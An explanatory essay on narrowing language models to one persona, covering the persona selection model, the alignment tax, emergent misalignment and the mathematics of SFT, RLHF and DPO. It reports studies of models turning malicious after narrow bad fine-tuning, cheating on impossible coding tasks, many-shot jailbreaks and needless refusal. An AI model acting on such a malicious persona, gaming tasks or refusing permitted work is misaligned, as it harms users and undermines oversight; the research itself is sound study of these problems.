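# Narrowing a language model's behaviour to one persona: what it costs in capability, variety, flexibility, honesty and robustness

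## What it means to narrow a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Developers first train the network on a huge stock of books, web pages, code and forum threads, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This phase is called pre-training, and it produces a base model.

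A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Developers use the term post-training for all the further training that makes a model an assistant. Tülu 3 405B, which has had this training, answered the same words in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms.

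Predicting text well also means predicting people. A network that continues a story about two colleagues chasing the same job does better if it represents what each of them wants and knows. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character, and it calls the characters personas. A persona, in this sense, is a character with stable traits and manner that the model can enact in text. The training text includes swindlers and bores, so the model's personas do too. Making the model larger does not make such personas rarer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that without any intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, even after innocuous prompts.

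### One prompt, several answers

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of someone who has found a neighbour's lost wallet, with a lot of cash inside, and asks what to do. The paper's "evil" reply is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. A base model could continue the question in several other ways. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

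| Reply | Base model | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the wallet back today, with all the cash in it | 40% | 94% |
| More questions of the same sort, as on a forum's index page | 30% | 3% |
| A joke about early retirement, then advice to return it | 20% | 2% |
| Keep the cash, return the empty wallet | 10% | 1% |

Each row stands for thousands of replies that say much the same thing in different words. Such a cluster is called a mode if the model gives it noticeable probability. Narrowing shifts probability onto fewer modes by changing the model's weights or its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). In the right-hand column, the hostile and useless replies have nearly vanished, as intended, but so has the joke, which nobody had complained about. The table doesn't show how much the replies within a row vary. The 94% might cover a hundred different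 pieces of good advice or a single paragraph repeated almost word for word.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution has moved. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies the new model gives. It is about 0.96 bits for the four rows above and would be zero for an unchanged model. KL divergence doesn't show which kinds of replies changed, so a model that lost only its jokes could score as high as one that lost only its malicious replies.

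Most narrowing is done with three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then makes answers that score well more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Lambert points out that RLHF works on whole responses and shows a model what to avoid as well as what to produce. SFT has no bad examples, so it lowers the probability of other answers only because the probabilities have to sum to one.

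A prompt can narrow a model's behaviour somewhat without any training. Askell and colleagues gave their models a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, each featuring a polite and accurate assistant, and the models continued in the same manner. But a prompt gives the model information about its current situation, while fine-tuning changes the probabilities it assigns to text in general, including text its trainers never had in mind. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will give very high probability to 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list will not do so without the preceding numbers in its prompt, though it will pick up the counting if the list continues.

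### The persona selection model

Each mode belongs to a single prompt, and a persona links the modes of many prompts. For example, a persona that advises keeping a neighbour's cash will probably also give dishonest advice about tax returns. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. Because of these correlations, training a model on one question may change its answers to others.

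In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned this into a general account of post-training called the persona selection model. Its formal version starts from a distribution over personas that the network learned in pre-training. This distribution contains rival hypotheses about the character who speaks in the "Assistant" turns of a dialogue. The character might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt with its answer, is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer and reduces the weight of the others. Training still leaves a distribution, so chance and context affect which version of the Assistant appears. On this view, one predicts the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

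Some of the evidence comes from how models generalise from their training. In emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. This is easier to explain if training teaches the model what sort of character is speaking than if it teaches isolated habits. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model wrote German when told to respond as Pangolin, though that training had contained no demonstrations of an assistant doing so.

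Other evidence comes from models' activations. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of chat models, the "Assistant axis", that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Tracing Persona Vectors* followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. At each checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted the model to write once with the trait and once against it, then subtracted the second set's average activations from the first's to get a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations during generation (activation steering) brings the trait out. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and still worked on the finished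 assistant. The pattern broadly held on a second model, Apertus-8B. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that simple classifiers detected emotional content as well from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned ones.

This is good evidence that the material for the Assistant exists before post-training begins, but weaker evidence that post-training only selects from that material. Marks and colleagues note that representations inherited from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will keep finding inherited ones. They also report behaviour that is hard to explain by selection alone. In one test, a passage written in the user's voice offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a coin flip, with a dice problem for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The model's next word was "heads" 88% of the time and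 "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text written in the user's voice.

Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting around it. It treated the request as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model would.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, leaves open how complete the theory is and whether it will still hold as post-training grows. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk post thinks the theory is already dated. The commenter argues that heavy reinforcement learning on tasks where a model acts and sees the results pushes it away from being a neutral simulator of any character and towards a central character of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah write, however,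 that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and their theory did not seem to predict any worse.

If post-training mostly selects one of the personas a model has already learned, the others should still be in the weights, and much of what narrowing seems to destroy should be recoverable. Some losses may be permanent if post-training increasingly rebuilds the network instead.

### Rare, hard to request, or gone

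When people say that training "removed" a behaviour, they may mean one of three things. The behaviour may be rare by default, so that a model asked what to do with a found wallet, with no further instructions, almost never recommends theft. It may be hard to request, so that a novelist who asks for a thief's answer gets a refusal or a thief who acts too morally. Or the model may have lost the ability, so that no prompt, steering or light retraining brings it back. A test that uses only plain prompts measures the default behaviour and can't distinguish between the other two cases.

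The OLMo-3 experiments distinguish behaviour that has been removed from behaviour that is only harder to bring out better than most experiments do. Persona vectors taken from the base model had less effect on some traits after post-training. Impoliteness became harder to bring out after SFT, whose example answers are polite, while evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out only at the DPO stage. Yet the vectors still worked on the final model, so the underlying direction had survived. Moskvoretskii and colleagues liken post-training to a volume control. The comparison fits the four traits they tested in models of seven or eight billion parameters, but it may not fit every skill in every model. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a behaviour it can bring out may still be unavailable to someone using only a chat window.

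A model's refusal doesn't show whether it lacks the knowledge requested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the opening lines of a document on producing anthrax, outside any chat. This makes the content very hard to obtain, but the model may still know it. Marks and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to enact a character who knows and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. A reader would see the same answer in both cases, and the facts would still be in the weights. Users sometimes get past refusals with many-shot jailbreaks, in which a long run of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests is enough to make it comply with the next one.

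### The alignment tax

Getting an AI system to act as people intend is usually called alignment, and what is lost in doing so is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which the researcher Paul Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible.

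Askell and colleagues took up the term in 2021 and measured the tax on real models by running the same tests with and without their fourteen-conversation prompt. On two sets of Python problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt, although the formatting of the questions affected scores far more. The prompt was a mild intervention, and the researchers warn that more intensive ones could still reduce performance.

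Ouyang and colleagues warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* expands on the commercial argument, suggesting that even a 10% penalty could drive customers to a less aligned competitor. It defines the performance tax as Z minus Z′, where Z is a model's score on some capability before alignment and Z′ is its score afterwards. A negative tax is therefore a gain. Researchers' time and delays to release are other kinds of tax. The performance loss can also be measured in computing power. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, it needs twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

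*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows the subtraction in two columns of scores, which come from the same method with its alignment strength set to 0 and to 2.

| Model | Test | Strength 0 | Strength 2 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K (school maths) | 82.22 | 65.50 | 16.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.39 | 69.31 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 56.37 | 61.05 | −4.68 |
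| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 57.01 | 54.74 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 59.78 | 60.01 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 54.29 | 61.07 | −6.78 |

The paper describes the drop in reasoning as slight, which is fair for Llama but hard to reconcile with Qwen's 17-point drop in maths. The alignment tax depends on the model and the measure, so a single figure for it would average a large loss with a respectable gain.

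*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the word "tax" from test scores to the side effects that targeting one value has on a model's other values. It reports that interventions with similar success on the target value can change the others in very different ways.

Narrowing a language model to one persona can make it worse in five ways. The most familiar is a loss of capability, where the model gets worse at maths, code or some other task. It loses variety if it gives everyone who asks the same question the same answer, and flexibility if it can no longer take up another role or viewpoint when told to. It becomes less honest if its stated confidence stops matching how often it is right, if it flatters users, or if it describes itself falsely. It lacks robustness if the persona breaks down over a long conversation or when someone deliberately tries to break it.

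## Choosing what to suppress and what to keep

Before training an assistant, a developer has to decide which behaviours should become rare, and how rare. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. These goals can conflict when, for example, a user wants a savage best-man speech and the company worries that screenshots of it would hurt its reputation.

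A developer can allow a behaviour in ordinary answers, hold it back until someone asks for it, or try to rule it out whatever the prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can lift, from defaults, which are the model's best guesses at what people want when they haven't said. Helping someone make a bomb would break a hard rule. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the policy against abuse is a default.

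The table applies these choices to a general assistant. The entries are examples, and the maker of a children's tutor would fill in the table differently.

| Behaviour | With no instructions | When a user asks for it | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for the user | Absent | A roast, or a rude character in a game | Urging a user in distress to self-harm |
| A villain's speech in a story | Absent from ordinary answers | Full menace, in the villain's own voice | Working bomb instructions inside the speech |
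| Arguing the opposing side | Brief, where the question is contested | The best case for that side | Invented evidence passed off as real |
| Needless refusal | Absent | Only as a joke or a character's line | Refusing a harmless request in earnest |

It is hard to train a model out of contempt for users while keeping its ability to write villains. "You are beneath my notice" is contemptuous when an assistant writes it to a user, but it is decent dialogue for a sorcerer addressing a prisoner. Training that penalises the words regardless of who is speaking is likely to weaken both behaviours.

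Needless refusal is easy to leave off the list of behaviours to suppress because a refusal looks safe. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of the answer that starts on the plan and disapproves of the one that starts with ethical questions for the founder. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, likewise treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harmfulness.

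### Traits come in bundles

A model's traits are correlated, so a developer can't train them one at a time, even though the table lists them in separate rows. An extreme example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw.

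Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user asks for ten quick ways to make money. The original model's list began with freelancing and selling valuables, while the list from the model trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

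The effect doesn't depend on imitating bad answers. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for wrong answers. The misalignment still spread, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy" persona, which the researchers took as a sign that training had drawn on something the model already represented.

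To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and tried steering with the top 1,000, of which ten stood out. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. Their explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that training strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad answers more probable, and this strengthens the character's other habits too.

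Owain Evans, whose research group TruthfulAI works on emergent misalignment, has offered a partial explanation of why training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. Speaking to Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026, he argued that an assistant that is treacherous about Python and decent about everything else would be a very odd character, and that pre-training text contains hardly any like it. A generally bad character is therefore a more probable fit. Evans said this was not a full explanation, because neural networks can learn very specific habits. Still, when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower outcome in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found no strong run that fitted the bad data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

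Most of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire, fiction or scathing reviews. Turning down all ten to suppress malice might make the model safer, but it would risk making its jokes and stories duller.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, but no more than 0.5% of the time after training on sound advice in the same fields. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

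They also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This suggests that training a model on stories about villains is less likely to misalign it than training it to answer users like one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep villains in fiction. However, the difference may lie partly in the phrasing, because a model wrote the answers and people wrote the documents. Yi and colleagues (2026), whom Vetter and colleagues cite, found that safety training limits how faithfully models play openly malevolent characters.

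Inspecting training examples one at a time may not reveal the character they teach together. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite soup and composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began calling itself Hitler and expressing his politics, although the training data contained no political questions.

### How well the damage reverses

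Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on ordinary tests. When Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health data seems to have changed the model's persona more thoroughly than its habit of writing insecure code.

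Evans described a case where the bad character remained. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for those involving fish or seafood, which contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. The team also tried corrective training and inoculation prompting, which gives the model an innocent reason for the bad answers while it learns them. Models treated in these ways looked almost entirely aligned on standard tests, but often misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. A near-zero misalignment score on general questions is therefore poor evidence that the bad character has gone.

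### Good behaviour spreads too

If bad behaviour spreads because it implies a bad character, good behaviour learned in training should spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for them in twelve fields. In one, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, while most of the robots are busy. Plans score higher if they avoid updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances.

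The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, which matters because extra training of any kind might raise scores. The baseline used OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data, and the other model had 5% of that mix replaced by the new conversations. On 53 alignment and safety evaluations built independently of the new data, the model trained on the new conversations did better on 44, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

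In a stricter experiment, the replacement 5% contained only conversations about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the baseline's 0.136. On a general misalignment test, its lead was small enough to be chance. Another run kept the original multi-field conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits, and produced no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations the team checked. The improvement therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from the choice of topics alone.

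This training did little measurable harm. The new model did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, competition maths, software engineering and instruction-following. But its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say how many of those were needless. Refusals don't explain the gains, since the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

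The new model also distinguished between roles. When a prompt told it to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on health evaluations fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. A prompt for a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. This is close to the goal in the table, a persona that resists harmful roles but still accepts useful ones. But the experiment only tested advisers speaking to users, so it doesn't show whether the model would also resist writing a bad doctor into a novel.

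Evans expects good behaviour to generalise too, but he argues that almost any departure from good character counts as misalignment, while developers want one particular kind of good character with very high reliability. A small amount of good data may move a model in the right direction without fully meeting that standard.

### Side effects on values and warnings

Side effects also appear when the target is modest. *Value Alignment Tax* studies ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, security and hedonism. It uses 264 generated everyday scenes and, for each of 56 finer-grained values, one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Models judge these actions before and after an intervention that targets a single value, and the paper measures how closely the shifts in different values move together from scene to scene. It counts all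 such linked movement as a tax, including changes that a developer might welcome.

One example is set at a free health fair. Before the intervention, the model's answer was to guide families to the services they needed and offer to watch their children. After a prompt with four examples of decisions that suppressed power, its answer was to "avoid stepping in or directing others" and wait quietly. Reducing dominance had also reduced helpfulness. The researchers picked this case because the change was large, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

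The overall figures are less dramatic. Across four models and four target values, the linkage score for prompting stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.02, even though the target value itself changed by widely different amounts. Only Qwen3-4B had its weights changed. Training it to favour security lowered its average score for security under both SFT and DPO, so training can move the target value the wrong way as well as cause side effects.

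In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) tried to change only the style of Qwen3.8-27B's answers. Originally, 97% of the model's Korean answers had bullet points, and the median answer was at least 1,329 characters long. After training on 519 short, plain examples, the model almost never used bullets, and its median answer was 152 characters. It also stopped giving many of the warnings that Korean industry rules call for in investment advice, such as that investors may lose their capital. The stricter of two automatic detectors found 27.6% of the expected warnings before the training and 6.1% after it.

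Most of this loss came with shorter answers. When Han told both models to keep their answers to a set length, the gap shrank from about 22 points to between three and five at 400 characters or more, and became undetectable at 200 or fewer. Further training on 1,076 answers that included the warnings raised the warning rate to 94.5%, with a median answer of only 204 characters, so the model could be trained to warn people and still be brief. One caveat is that Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of answers in the warning tests.

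A second, much smaller side effect was on how often the model guessed. Han tested the models on questions about social groups where the evidence was insufficient and the right answer was "unknown". The original model named someone anyway 18.6% of the time. Style training raised this by an average of 0.8 percentage points over three runs, although the change was not statistically significant in two of them. Training on the same questions with the usual long answers lowered it by 1.5 points. The form of the answers somewhat influenced how readily the model guessed, but Han's further experiments could not establish which feature of the form was responsible.

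### What kind of assistant to aim for

Developers and researchers disagree about what to aim for, and so about which losses matter. Anthropic wants a strong character with good judgement, and in the constitution it published in January 2026 it generally favours values and judgement over strict rules. Its best argument is that training a model on a narrow rule may change its behaviour more broadly. If developers train a model to follow a rule meant to protect users, such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even where that doesn't serve the person, the model might learn "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" and become more self-protective everywhere.

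Emergent misalignment makes this plausible, although the constitution presents the example as a risk and reports no experiment on it. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite more direct support from Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct improved a model's alignment in new situations more than demonstrations alone did. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, so it keeps fixed rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

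OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on defaults that users can change. The best argument for this is that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. OpenAI points out that people disagree about ethics and that greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs are right. Under the Model Spec, a model can adjust its tone to the context but should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that the user knows it has happened. The weakness of this approach is that defaults still determine what people see if they never change them. It also works only if the model can still do what users ask instead after training.

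*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) starts from the fact that an assistant serves people with different values. A single answer to a contested question hides their disagreement, even if its tone is balanced. The paper describes how a model could instead set out the range of reasonable answers, take a particular viewpoint on request, or vary its answers to match how common each one is in a given population.

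These aims lead to different replies when a user asks whether to lower the voting age to sixteen. Anthropic's approach leaves the reply largely to the model's judgement. OpenAI's calls for an objective answer by default and a one-sided case on request. A pluralist might want the answers to vary as public opinion does, some for the change and some against. One persona can describe several views, or argue any of them on request. It is much less suited to reproducing the spread of opinion in a population, because that requires different answers to the same question, and narrowing tends to make answers more alike.

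## How training narrows the distribution, and how far to push it

How much training narrows the range of a model's answers depends on the method and on how hard a developer applies it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call the second factor post-training pressure in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. A developer can raise it by training for more steps or by loosening any constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. SFT, RLHF and DPO all narrow the distribution further under higher pressure, but they redistribute probability differently.

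### SFT: imitating one answer

For each token of an example answer, SFT computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this as fitting a target in which the example's token has probability 1 and every other token has 0.

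Suppose the example answer to the wallet question begins with "Return", and the model gives that word a probability of 60%. The loss is 0.51. It would be 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, and it reaches zero only at 100%. Training can therefore always reduce the loss a little by taking probability from other openings, including good ones. The effect compounds over the answer. If the answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, it has a 0.5% chance of reproducing the answer word for word. At 99% per token, the chance is 61%.

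Dierking and colleagues state that a network able to represent any distribution would reach the lowest loss by giving the example answer a probability of exactly one. Real networks fall short of this because they share weights between prompts and developers stop training early, but they can get close quickly. When Dierking and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, always with the same side as the right answer, the models learned to choose that side on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first epoch (one pass through the training data).

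Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model this much. If the data contained six answers to a prompt in one style and three in another, the loss would be lowest when the model produced the two styles in a two-to-one ratio. The narrowing comes from having one answer per prompt, or many answers in the same style. Some of it is harmless. *SED-SFT* (2026) points out that variety doesn't need to be preserved at certain tokens, and that preserving it there may reduce accuracy. After "George W.", for instance, there is little reason to keep alternatives to "Bush".

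Repeating the same examples narrows the model further. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models for about ten epochs and tracked their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, entropy dropped markedly after each epoch, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent the drops.

### RLHF: reweighting the model's own answers

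Once the reward model has learned the raters' preferences, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. This repeats over many prompts. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has usually had some SFT already, helps to keep the text coherent. Training therefore maximises

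average reward − (KL divergence from the starting model ÷ β)

A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure. Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty instead, so their 0.001 is 1,000 here. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that shows why the formula's distribution is the solution. The current model falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by exactly the KL divergence between the model and that distribution, divided by β. A KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are the same, so no other distribution does as well.

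Z cancels when one divides the formula for one answer by the formula for another, which leaves a rule for the odds between them:

new odds = starting odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

In an invented example, a model answers a request for advice in good style A 60% of the time, good style B 30% of the time, and with a nasty reply 10% of the time. The reward model scores these 1, 0.9 and 0.

| β | Style A | Style B | Nasty reply | Average reward | KL divergence (bits) |
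|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.870 | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 0.930 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 0.09% | 0.976 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0.0006% | 0.984 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 94% | 6% | 0.00000003% | 0.994 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.3% | effectively 0 | 1.000 | 0.71 |

Training makes the nasty reply very rare long before it does the same to style B. The nasty reply's reward is ten times as far below A's as B's is, so its odds relative to A fall by a factor of exp(β), while B's fall by a factor of only exp(β ÷ 10). By the time the nasty reply's odds have fallen by a factor of a million, B's have fallen by a factor of about four.

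How far to raise β depends on how serious the harm is. At β = 10, a service that answered a billion such requests would still send about 6,400 nasty replies. That might be tolerable if the replies were merely rude, but not if they encouraged suicide. At β = 20, it would send fewer than one on average, and style B would still make up 6% of answers. Raising β further to 50 would nearly eliminate style B and add almost no safety.

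This result holds only if the reward model gives the nasty reply a low score. Suppose raters found the reply funny and the reward model gave it 0.8. At β = 10 it would still make up 1.9% of answers. Pushing it below 0.001% would take a β of nearly 50, which would also cut style B to about 0.3%. Correcting the reward would sacrifice much less variety than raising β.

The formula never assigns exactly zero probability to an answer that the starting model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on very few kinds of answer. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee has little practical use, because hardly anyone will see a style that appears 0.3% of the time.

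### DPO: widening a gap

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the constant, so DPO can compute the difference from the model's own probabilities. It then adjusts the weights to raise the preferred answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

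Only the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's matters, so the preferred answer doesn't have to become more likely. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling by a larger proportion. If the preferred answer went from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the odds between them would improve from 2:1 to 10:1. But 19 percentage points of probability would have moved to unrated answers outside the training pair.

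The DPO loss never quite reaches zero, because widening the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses always reduces it a little more. If a single rater preferred A to B, the pair doesn't show whether other raters would have disagreed, and it keeps pushing the model towards A until training stops or other pairs counteract it.

### When the target has only one mode

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that, under common settings, even perfect training would produce a model that puts nearly all its probability on one mode. Researchers have often blamed the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on too little exploration or poor regularisation. Under these settings, however, the loss follows from the objective the developer chose, so a better training algorithm would only produce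 this collapse more reliably.

Their argument applies the rule for odds to a penalty equivalent to β = 1,000, which they describe as commonly used. With this penalty, if two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The worked example uses milder numbers.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. In maths training, every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model used one valid method a thousand times as often as another, the ideal trained model would too, whatever the value of β.

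When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines whether the common answer or the better-scoring one ends up more likely. If the rewards in the worked example are swapped, so that the common style A gets 0.9 and the rarer style B gets 1, the two are equally likely at β = 6.9. A is more likely below that value and B is more likely above it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two good modes. The formula predicted the switch at β = 7.6, and in the trained model it occurred between 6.7 and 10. Raising β can therefore make a rare, excellent answer likely, but only a limited range of β gives both answers a substantial share.

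Changing the form of the KL penalty may not prevent narrowing. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. RLHF normally uses the "reverse" form, while SFT minimises the "forward" form. Penalties of either kind can lead to one mode or to several, depending on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. Textbooks associate reverse KL with settling on one mode and forward KL with covering them all, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit a target with several modes.

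They also rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, equally for producing a 1 or a 2 when asked to choose randomly between them. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have left the odds unchanged. Unless the model almost never wrote 2 to begin with, training narrowed its output more than the formula predicts.

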